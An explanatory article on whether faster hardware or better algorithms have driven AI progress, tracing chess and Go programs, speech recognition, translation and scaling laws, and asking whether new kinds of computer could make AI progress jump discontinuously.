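# Brute force, algorithms and new kinds of computer: what has driven AI progress, and whether hardware could make it jump

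## What brute force, algorithms and sudden progress mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved since the 1950s partly because computers became faster and cheaper, and partly because researchers found better ways to use them. People who study the field disagree about which mattered more, in a debate often called "brute force versus algorithms". Engineers are now developing machines that work quite differently from today's chips, including quantum computers and processors that calculate with light. The debate matters for forecasting whether AI would keep improving at its usual pace if one of these machines succeeded, or could jump.

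Forecasts that extend past trends assume that the pace of progress will hold. If hardware alone can cause a jump, such forecasts could fail without any warning in the earlier data. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a set of historical case studies by a group that researches AI forecasting, adds that if advanced AI arrived in a large jump, it would arguably be more likely to come sooner than predicted, to shift power and to be dangerous. Research on when present trends will reach human-level ability would also matter less than research on how to prepare for a jump or get some warning of one.

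### Two contrasts in one phrase

The phrase "brute force versus algorithms" mixes two contrasts. The first is between two ways a program can find an answer. In brute-force search, it tries very many possibilities with little knowledge of which are promising. With hand-coded knowledge, it relies on rules and rules of thumb that people write into it from their own understanding of the task. The second contrast is between improvement caused by more calculation and improvement caused by a better method.

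Chess is the usual example of the limits of pure search. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) assumed that a typical position has about 30 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 40 moves by each player, which gives about 10^120 possible games. A machine that examined one game every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

Each further move multiplies the number of positions to search. With b choices at each move, a search d moves deep ends in b^d positions. A computer k times faster can therefore search only ln k / ln b moves deeper. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, put b at about 35 for chess and about 250 for the board game Go. A thousandfold faster computer would thus search ln 1000 / ln 35 = 1.9 moves deeper in chess, or about one more move by each player,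 and 1.25 moves deeper in Go.

Shannon proposed stopping the search early and scoring the position with a formula. A queen counted 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with half a point off for each weak pawn and a tenth of a point added for each available move. He described the last two weights as rough estimates. Such a formula is hand-coded knowledge, and it can mislead. According to the Computer History Museum's history of computer chess, programs full of human rules of thumb tended to discard brilliant moves that looked bad, and programs with less knowledge but faster hardware came to beat them. Most programs still combined hand-coded knowledge with brute-force search. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and is the standard example of brute force, scored positions with a handcrafted formula.

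Alpha-beta pruning shows why the two contrasts need separating. Once a program has found one strong reply to a move it is considering, it skips the opponent's other replies, because the move is already refuted. According to the museum, this cuts the effective number of choices in chess from 38 to 6, and sometimes to 3. With 6 choices, a machine a thousand times faster can search 3.9 moves deeper, compared with 1.9 moves deeper with 38. The technique contains no knowledge of chess and works in other two-player games, so it counts as brute force when search is contrasted with human knowledge, but as an algorithm when better methods are contrasted with faster machines. Two people could therefore disagree about how to classify it and both be right, without noticing that they mean different things.

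Learning further complicates the distinction between brute force and algorithms. A training procedure automatically sets a program's internal numbers, called parameters, using data or the program's own play. The procedure is an algorithm that somebody had to invent, but running it can also take an enormous amount of calculation.

AlphaGo, the Go program that Silver and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, did both. It judged positions with neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic whose parameters come from training. In its match against the European champion, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. It still relied on brute force, because each evaluation took several orders of magnitude more computation than a traditional scoring rule, and the distributed version ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips. To train the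 network that scored positions, the team had the program play 30 million games against itself. A single pass through the trained network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games from the position with the program's strongest move-picking network, and used 15,000 times less computation, so training had in effect done much of the search in advance.

### Compute and scaling laws

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Because compute is a total, a slow machine running for a year can supply as much as a fast one running for a day.

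Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimated their training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. By this estimate, one training pass of the largest model in the paper's main experiments (1.5 billion parameters) over the largest dataset (23 billion tokens) takes about 2 × 10^20 FLOP.

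Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's error fell along a smooth curve as compute rose, over many orders of magnitude. A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) gives the general form in one line:

L(C) = E + A·C^α, with α < 0

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and C is training compute. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, A sets the scale of the rest, and α sets how fast it shrinks. The fit uses the best model found at each level of compute, so it assumes that the developer divides compute sensibly between a larger model and more data. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, gives a common version with separate terms for model size and data: L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the exponents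 α and β are now both positive.

The exponents are small, so even much faster hardware would lower the loss only modestly. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a law without the E term, in which loss varies as compute to the power of −0.05. Under that law, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 29%, and halving it takes about a millionfold increase. They expected the curve to flatten eventually, since the loss cannot reach zero. A lower loss does not translate simply into usefulness, though, and a modest fall may accompany a large gain on a particular task.

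For games, researchers usually measure performance in Elo, a player rating scale named after the physicist Arpad Elo. In the usual formula, the stronger player's expected score depends only on the difference D between the two ratings and equals 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives about 76%, the same figure as in the rating table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023). Because the scale is logarithmic, adding points multiplies the odds. A 200-point lead means odds of roughly 3 to 1, and a 400-point lead means 10 to 1. If a program's rating rises at a steady rate, its odds against an older rival with a fixed rating therefore grow exponentially.

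### Putting methods and machines in one unit

Comparing a better method with a bigger computer requires a common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain. After adding an improvement to a model trained with compute C, researchers estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to perform equally well. The gain is C′/C, so an improvement that helps as much as using five times the training compute has a gain of 5.

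One of the cases Davidson and colleagues studied was Toolformer, a language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outscored GPT-3, which took about 20 times more compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, so its gain on those tests is above 20. Gains can vary widely between tests. Cleaning the training data and then taking the most common of many answers gave a gain above 6 on two science and engineering benchmarks and above 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues took their numbers from other people's experiments and do not claim much confidence in any single estimate. They also warn that a gain of 5 on one test need not be worth five times the compute overall, since extra training compute tends to improve performance on many kinds of task.

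A deeper difficulty is that the gain from a new method can depend on how much compute the developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new one needs only C/f(C) to match it. The paper compares the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at a loose error target and 29 times more efficient at a stricter one, which takes more compute to reach.

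The scaling law explains how this can happen. If two methods share the same E and have exponents α_old and α_new, then f(C) grows in proportion to C^(1 − α_old/α_new). If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and the new method is better by the same factor at every scale. If the new method has a larger exponent, its advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained only small models, of up to 29 million parameters, so any estimate of the advantage at the scale of leading systems is an extrapolation. But if they are right, no single share of progress can be credited to algorithms, because the Transformer was a better method whose advantage grew as compute became cheaper.

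*Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) points out that faster hardware also lets researchers run more experiments in a given time, which speeds up the search for better algorithms. Better software, in turn, can let a program use many processors at once that would otherwise sit idle.

### How large a jump is

AI Impacts calls abrupt progress far above the trend a discontinuity, and measures its size by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large.

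Most trends in computing are exponential, so converting a jump into years of progress requires logarithms. On a trend that grows g-fold a year, a jump by a factor of J equals ln J / ln g years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* subtracts the years that passed since the previous data point, so a century of stagnation followed by a jump that makes up a century's worth of progress does not count as a discontinuity.

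How many years of progress a hardware jump represents depends heavily on the trend used for comparison. A new chip that delivered a thousand times more FLOP per dollar would be 26 years ahead of the ordinary trend in FLOP per dollar, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts at about 1.3-fold growth a year. The compute that goes into notable AI models has grown much faster, by 4.1-fold a year in the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use, because developers have also been spending more. If developers kept their budgets steady and bought the new chips, training compute would also rise a thousandfold, which is only 4.9 years of progress on this faster trend.

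| Trend | Growth per year | Size of a thousandfold jump | Jump needed for a 10-year discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3-fold | 26 years | 14-fold |
| Compute used to train notable models | 4.1-fold | 4.9 years | about 1.3 million-fold |

So the same invention could be a moderate discontinuity in the price of computing but not in the training of AI. How early any new ability would arrive is a separate question, because methods improve too.

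In the historical cases, too, whether something counts as a jump depends on the metric. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons put explosive energy per unit of weight about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend. It found no clear sign that they improved the energy available per dollar, though it considers the evidence on cost weak. The size of a jump also depends on the curve used for the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which steepens faster. AI Impacts chose its trend lines by judgement, and it reserves the word "robust" for jumps that clearly depart from a well-established trend. A claim that some new computer would make AI "jump" therefore means little unless it specifies the metric and the trend.

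### Hardware overhang

Computing power and AI methods can advance at different rates. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software for them is written. More generally, a hardware overhang exists when there is far more computing power than current AI methods can use well. A better method could use that power immediately, and a great many powerful systems would probably follow soon after the first.

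Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, while inference (running the finished model to get answers) takes about 2. The compute used to train a model could therefore run the finished model on about three times as much text as it was trained on. This ignores limits such as memory, but it means that whoever can train a powerful system usually has the machines to run many copies of it.

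In the opposite situation, the software exists before the hardware to run it is affordable. The first powerful AI would then be very expensive, and it would stay rare until computing became cheaper. A sudden fall in the price of computing could therefore have a sudden effect on AI. Under an overhang, the missing piece is a method, so a new kind of computer would only add to the computing power that nobody yet knows how to use.

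## How AI moved from search and hand-coded knowledge to learning

Early AI programs searched among possible answers, guided by knowledge that people had written by hand. Today's leading systems get most of that knowledge from training. Many of them still search, but what they search through and what guides them have changed. Board games show this change most clearly, because their rules stay the same for decades and every match gives a result.

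### Shannon's two strategies for chess

A program that looks ahead has to allow for its opponent's choices as well as its own. The standard method, minimax, works backwards from the last positions it reaches. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, so there are nine positions to score. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White. The worst outcomes of White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. A deeper search repeats the two steps, taking the minimum at Black's turns and the maximum at White's.

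Shannon described two ways to use this. A "type A" program examines every legal move to a fixed depth. He calculated that looking three moves ahead for each side would mean scoring about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move at a million positions a second. Such a program would also play badly, since it might stop halfway through an exchange of queens and score the position as a queen ahead. A "type B" program examines only plausible moves. One hand-written function checks whether a position is quiet enough to score, and another ranks moves by how worthwhile they are to explore, with checks, captures and threats near the top.

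Shannon favoured type B, and human play seemed to support him. When the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked a chess master to think aloud about a move, the master considered 44 positions in all. But Shannon warned against screening out strong moves that look like blunders. He also noted that his program would never learn from its mistakes. He suggested a second program that would adjust the weights in the scoring formula based on game results, but thought the methods known at the time were not very practical.

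Programmers had built both types by the end of the 1950s. According to the UC Irvine course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997*, a type A program at Los Alamos played simplified chess on a 6×6 board. It took 12 minutes to search two moves ahead for each side, and it beat weak players. A type B program on an IBM 704 played full chess, searching to the same depth in 8 minutes, and was as good as a passable amateur. Type B remained the more popular approach until the 1970s, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*.

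Alpha-beta pruning then greatly reduced the computation type A needed. Suppose a program working through Shannon's small tree has already found that White's first move is worth +1. It turns to the second move, and the first reply it examines is worth −7. The second move can therefore be worth no more than −7, so the program skips the other two replies. If the same thing happens with the third move, the program scores five positions instead of nine and reaches the same decision.

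Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, gives the general formula for this best case. With W moves in every position and a search D moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, the number of final positions falls from W^D to

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding D/2 up and down. With 35 moves per position and a depth of six, that is 85,749 positions instead of 1.8 billion. The program in effect faces √35, or about 6, choices per move, so it can look roughly twice as deep in the same time.

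Alpha-beta's saving depends on examining good moves first. If the program always tries the worst move first, it prunes almost nothing. Even a program that considers every legal move therefore relies on clever methods to reduce the work, and Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* describes the usual ones. Programs search to depth one, then two, then three, and use each round to order the moves for the next. They first try replies that refuted similar moves, and they store positions they have already scored in case another sequence of moves leads there.

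### From Chess 4.0 to Deep Blue

In 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University rewrote their chess program, which had won the first three North American computer championships. The old versions were type B programs, which searched only the moves that a simple scoring function rated highest. Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)* quotes the two programmers as saying that "we dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching", although it was ostensibly the more primitive algorithm.

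The new program, Chess 4.0, won the North American title that year, and its successors dominated computer chess for the rest of the decade. Full-width search was not necessarily the cause, because Slate and Atkin had redesigned almost everything else too. Chess 4.0 also lost to Chaos, a selective program, at the first world championship in 1974. But later versions kept improving, and in 1978 Chess 4.7 won one game and drew another in a match it lost to the Scottish master David Levy. Internet Chess Club's *A Chronology of Computer Chess* (2025) lists that win as the first by a computer over a human master in serious competition.

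Ken Thompson and Joe Condon's Belle, from Bell Labs, used special circuits to track the position and help score it. At the 1980 world championship, Belle tied with Chaos, by then one of the few selective programs left, and won the playoff convincingly. Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge. One playoff is weak evidence, but other programmers were reaching the same conclusion. The program that became Cray Blitz, world champion in 1983, was selective at first. Its programmers abandoned selective search when they got a faster computer, because the time saved by discarding moves had often not been worth the risk. A faster computer lets a full-width program look deeper without correcting any flaws in a selective program's rules.

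Much of AI research was moving away from search and towards hand-coded knowledge. From the 1960s Ed Feigenbaum of Stanford and others built "expert systems", which held specialists' knowledge as large collections of if–then rules. By the Computer History Museum's account, they reasoned that the more knowledge a program had, the less it needed to search. Companies sold many such systems in the 1980s, while the builders of chess machines were using custom hardware to search more positions.

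Deep Blue came out of that effort. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls that one of his original goals for its predecessor, Deep Thought, was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran about a thousand times faster. The version of Deep Blue that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 had 480 custom chess chips, 16 on each of the 30 nodes of an IBM supercomputer. It examined 200 million positions a second on average, according to design slides from the chip design conference Hot Chips.

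The Computer History Museum credits the victory mainly to speed, since Deep Blue used mostly the same software techniques as programs of 20 years earlier. Its designers gave more weight to knowledge. In the Hot Chips slides, they called chip speed "secondary" and aimed to put every evaluation term from chess books onto the chip, along with extra terms for computers' known weaknesses. Murray Campbell, Joe Hoane and Hsu wrote in *Deep Blue* (2002) that the chip recognised roughly 8,000 patterns, and that they had created or tuned most of the features and weights by hand.

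Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in 1996. Campbell told AI Business, in *25 Years Ago Today*, that for the rematch the team made the system twice as fast but also "added a lot more knowledge about chess". With about six effective choices per move, doubling the speed lets the system search only 0.4 of a move deeper (ln 2 / ln 6). So the added knowledge may well have mattered more than the speed, though two six-game matches are far too few to be sure.

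### Go and learned judgement

The same approach failed in Go. With about 250 moves available, even perfect alpha-beta pruning would leave √250, or about 16, effective choices per move. The bigger obstacle was scoring the positions at the end of the search. Counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead in chess, but in Go all stones are alike, and the value of a group depends on whether it will survive, which may not become clear until dozens of moves later. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and games, no scientist ever found successful rules of thumb for Go. Without them, a faster computer would have searched more positions but still could not have scored them accurately.

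Monte Carlo tree search got round the problem by doing without a scoring formula. Rémi Coulom introduced it in 2006, and Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published an influential version the same year. To judge a position, the program plays the game out to the end with random or nearly random moves, many times, and counts how often each side wins. It then concentrates on the moves that have done well. One common rule picks the move with the highest value of

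w/n + c·√(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of playouts that began with this move, w is how many of them were wins, and N is the total number of playouts from the position. The second term is large for moves that the program has rarely tried, and c sets how much weight they get. The search therefore runs deep along promising lines and stays shallow elsewhere. It is selective, as Shannon wanted, but it selects moves using playout results instead of a hand-written screening function. No move is ruled out permanently, because the second term slowly rises for any move the program neglects.

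Go programs improved quickly but were still much weaker than the best humans. In 2008 the program MoGo, running on 800 processor cores, needed a nine-stone head start to beat the professional Kim Myungwan. Random playouts are unreliable when a single precise reply decides the outcome, because a random player will usually miss it.

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks. One, trained on about 30 million positions from human games, suggested plausible moves. Another estimated who would win, and the program averaged that estimate with the result of a fast playout. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), used neither human games nor playouts.

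AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues explain in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), its network takes a position and produces two outputs. One is p, a probability for each possible move, and the other is v, the expected result. The search favours moves with a high probability, a good average value and few visits so far. The number of visits each move receives then gives a second set of probabilities, π, which normally reflects better judgement than p because the search has looked ahead. Once the game ends with a result z (−1, 0 or +1), training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

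l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the predicted result towards the real one. The second pulls the move choice the network makes before searching towards the search's result, and the third keeps the parameters small. A better network improves the next search, which then supplies better training targets. The process starts from random parameters and the rules of the game.

The three chess programs differ greatly in how many positions they examine:

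| Program | Hardware during play | Positions per second | Where its scoring came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | 480 chess chips in a supercomputer | about 200 million | Mostly written and tuned by hand |
| Stockfish (2016 champion version) | 44 processor cores | about 60 million | Handcrafted features, weights tuned partly by hand |
| AlphaZero | 4 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) and 44 processor cores | about 60,000 | Learned from self-play |

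In results published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest, a lead of about 52 Elo points. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) had reported a larger lead of about 100 points from an earlier match, with 28 wins and no losses in 100 games. In that match each program had a fixed minute per move, and Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, so the size of the lead depends on the conditions. The 2018 result is still striking because AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it was examining about one ten-thousandth as many positions.

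Like AlphaGo, AlphaZero examined fewer positions but did not calculate less, and its training required further computation. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 TPUs for about nine hours to generate the self-play games for chess. The four TPUs that AlphaZero played on would have needed around 15 months to generate them.

The learned network still played much better with search. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured AlphaGo Zero with and without its tree search. The full program had a rating of 5,185. The network alone, playing the move to which it assigned the highest probability, reached 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion.

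In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network designed to run fast on ordinary processors, and in 2023 they removed the handcrafted scoring formula altogether. They kept the alpha-beta search, so learning replaced the chess engine's hand-coded knowledge but not its brute-force search.

### Speech recognition and machine translation

The study of language went through a similar change, in which linguists' rules gave way first to statistics and then to neural networks. Many speech recognisers of the early 1970s relied on hand-written rules about sounds and grammar. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM instead treated recognition as a problem of probability. Given a recording A, their system looked for the word sequence W with the highest value of

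P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. The system estimated this probability from recorded speech. The second is the probability of the words themselves, which the system estimated by counting word sequences in large amounts of text. People still supplied some knowledge by hand, such as pronunciation dictionaries.

Neural networks later replaced an older statistical method for modelling how words sound. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012), Hinton, Deng and colleagues compared the two methods on recorded telephone conversations. With 309 hours of training speech, the older method got 27.4% of words wrong and the neural network 18.5%. The older method reached 18.6% with 2,000 hours. On this test, switching to the neural network therefore reduced errors about as much as training the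 older method on six and a half times as much data. Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) uses speech recognition, chess and Go as examples to argue that general methods that exploit growing compute win in the end.

In 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a machine translation system that turned Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Around 1990, another IBM group applied the probability formula from speech recognition to translation, learning from the English and French records of the Canadian parliament. Neural systems replaced the statistical ones in the 2010s. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) reported that the new system made 60% fewer errors on average than Google's previous one, as judged by people on simple, isolated sentences.

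Translation systems also kept using search, because there are far too many possible sentences to score each one. A system typically builds its output word by word and keeps a handful of the most probable partial sentences at each step. Google's neural system did this, as its statistical predecessors had, but training replaced the earlier means of judging which partial sentences were good.

### Where brute force stayed strong

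Some questions call for certainty, which a learned estimate cannot give. In chess endgames, a computer can provide it by working backwards from checkmates to label every position with a few pieces as a win, draw or loss. Thompson did this for king and queen against king and rook, and found that the side with the rook could hold out for up to 31 moves by keeping the rook away from its king, which players had thought was a mistake. In 1978 he challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with the queen against the computer within the 50 moves the rules allow. Browne failed, studied the ending at length, and captured the rook on the 50th move of his second attempt. Regan reports that tables for all positions with up to seven pieces occupy 140 terabytes and include a win that takes 545 moves.

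Checkers (draughts) has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The project had begun in 1989 and used up to 200 computers at once. They tabulated all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start of the game until they reached positions in the tables.

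Even so, the computers examined only a tiny fraction of the possible positions. To prove that a player can hold a draw, the search must consider every move by the opponent but only one adequate reply to each. It can skip the player's other options, as in alpha-beta pruning. The search took roughly 10^14 calculations, or one for every five million possible positions.

Mathematicians have applied the same approach to problems outside games. A Pythagorean triple is a set of whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether all the whole numbers can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is entirely one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that this is impossible. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for those up to 7,825.

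There are 2^7825 ways to colour 7,825 numbers with two colours. That figure has more than 2,300 digits, so trying every colouring was impossible. The three researchers turned the problem into a logical formula with one true-or-false variable for each number and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of values can make a formula true. One method split the problem into about a million smaller ones, using rules of thumb designed for this task to choose the splits. A second method then worked on each part. Whenever its choices led to a contradiction, it identified the ones responsible and added a condition forbidding that combination, which also ruled out every other colouring that contained it.

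The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes, which another program checked. The proof is a standard example of brute force because of its size, but Heule, Kullmann and Marek said their specially designed splitting rules were important in making it feasible.

### Search on top of learned models

Since 2024, language models have brought back search in another form. Before answering, reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, write a long chain of intermediate steps where they can try an approach, find an error and start again. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one such model without worked solutions, by rewarding it for correct final answers and for following a required format. On a difficult American mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved on a single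 attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and its chains of reasoning grew much longer.

This is a looser kind of search than AlphaZero's, since the model usually writes one continuous text and keeps no tree of alternatives. DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search but found it hard to scale up, because text has vastly more possible continuations than a chess position does and the company could not easily train a network to judge half-finished reasoning. Earlier Go programs had a similar difficulty judging unfinished games.

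AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches through computer programs. It starts with a working program and an automatic test that scores it. A language model takes some of the best programs so far and proposes changes to their code. AlphaEvolve runs and scores the altered versions, then keeps the good ones in a database for the next round. Evolutionary search of this kind is decades old, but earlier systems mostly altered programs at random, and most random changes break a program. A language model has learned from a great deal of human-written code which changes are likely to make sense.

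*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous general method, from 1969, needed 49. The system also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. On two test problems, the results got worse when the team switched off the evolutionary process or used only a smaller language model, so both the search and the learned guidance contributed. The method works only where a program can score answers automatically, as it can with a finished game of chess.

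AlphaEvolve's language model stays the same, and only its database of programs improves. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) let the model keep training on its own attempts at the single problem it is trying to solve. They report new best results on several mathematical and programming problems, including code for graphics chips that ran up to twice as fast as the previous best. They used an openly available model and spent a few hundred dollars per problem.

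## Does computing power or do ideas drive AI? The two views

The learned systems that replaced hand-coded knowledge in chess, Go, speech recognition and translation also used far more computation than the programs before them. Some researchers conclude that cheaper computing caused most of the progress, and that the methods that succeeded were those that could use it. Others reply that people had to invent those methods, and that faster computers running the old ones would have achieved much less.

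### The case for computing power

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for the first view. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over 70 years of AI research and argued roughly as follows:

1. The cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially.
2. Building human knowledge of a task into a program helps at first, but the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge eventually gets in the way of further progress.
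3. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows, apparently without limit.
4. So, over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, general methods based on search and learning win by a large margin.

Sutton also explained why researchers keep making what he regards as the same mistake. The available computing power hardly changes during a single project, so building human knowledge into a program is one of the few ways to get better results, and researchers find it satisfying. But it takes time away from methods that improve with more computation, and it tends to complicate programs in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

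Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Early vision programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed local features. Neural networks use none of these and perform much better. Sutton concluded that researchers should stop building in their own ideas about space, objects or symmetry. He argued that because the world is endlessly complex, they should build in only methods that let a program discover such things for itself.

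Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had been making a related argument about timing since the 1970s. He thought that AI improved at about the pace at which researchers got faster computers, and that it could not match people until those computers approached the capacity of the brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that capacity from the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

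10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it would take 10^14 instructions per second. Moravec expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS because funding shrank and researchers moved to cheaper machines. After 1990, the power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to recognise speech and drive vehicles long distances. Chess programs had kept improving in the decades before 1990, when computer companies lent chess programmers the largest machines. This comparison supports Moravec's view that computing power drives AI progress, though chess is also unusually easy to define as a problem.

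The brain estimate is crude. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled putting it at 10^12 in the 1970s, 10^13 in the 1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. But on an exponential trend, a hundredfold error amounts to only 6.6 doublings, or seven to ten years at the doubling times of 12 to 18 months that Moravec reported for the 1980s and 1990s.

A bigger problem is that the estimate gives a date for sufficient hardware without showing that anyone would know what to run on it. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and a pioneer of AI, believed that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field was missing theoretical breakthroughs. But Moravec's observations suggest that hardware determines which methods are worth using. Carefully handcrafted vision programs did best at 1 MIPS, but at 100 MIPS programs could have so many adjustable parameters that automatic learning set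 them better than programmers could. Programs that read printed text changed in the same way. In the late 1980s they ran on 10-MIPS computers and used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Their successors, on machines above 100 MIPS, learned unusual typefaces from examples.

Language models are the most recent evidence for this view. The scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted implies that a developer can make a better model by using more compute, without any new theory of language. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, quotes Gwern Branwen's account of OpenAI as a company that bet everything on this "scaling hypothesis". In that account, OpenAI expected simple algorithms and very large, simple networks to produce powerful abilities, which it could then use to earn money for more compute.

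### The case for ideas

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week. His *A Better Lesson* argued that researchers had moved their ingenuity to a different part of the work and stopped counting it. His first example was the convolutional network, the standard design for labelling images. It applies the same small detector at every position, so it can recognise an object anywhere in the image. People designed that feature, and Brooks thought that making a network learn it would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. Sutton had also mentioned convolution, as one of the few things still built into modern networks. The two agree about the facts, but each counts the design in favour of his own view.

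Brooks made a similar point about data. A network for a self-driving car had classified a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, but the network had not learned to recognise colours reliably from tens of millions of images. Brooks argued that if people collected and labelled enough images to teach it, they would be building in knowledge just as surely as if they programmed the colour rule directly.

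He also objected to the amount of power, money and data that AI systems needed. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while the computers in a self-driving car needed about 2,500. Many of the networks of the time were so expensive to train that only very large companies could afford it, and they needed up to billions of examples where a person might need a handful. Moravec had given a partial answer in 1998: each animal has to learn for itself, but a trained program can be copied to any number of machines, which spreads the cost of training. Copying does not reduce the power each machine uses, however.

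Brooks thought that the slowing of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, made matters worse. Nielsen was more optimistic and guessed that computing power per dollar might still rise a millionfold over the next few decades. At the recent 1.3-fold yearly growth in FLOP per dollar, that would take about 53 years. Falling prices, the subject of Sutton's first premise, account for only about a fifth of the 4.1-fold yearly growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale (ln 1.3 / ln 4.1).

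The general methods, such as alpha-beta pruning, Monte Carlo tree search and the Transformer, also had to be invented, and faster machines alone would not have produced them. Sutton's essay allows for this, since he wrote of speech recognition that computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". He went further in *Richard Sutton*, an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in September 2025. He said that gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters, does not by itself make a network handle new situations well. When a network does so, he said, it is because researchers kept trying designs until they found one that worked, which is very close to what Brooks had said.

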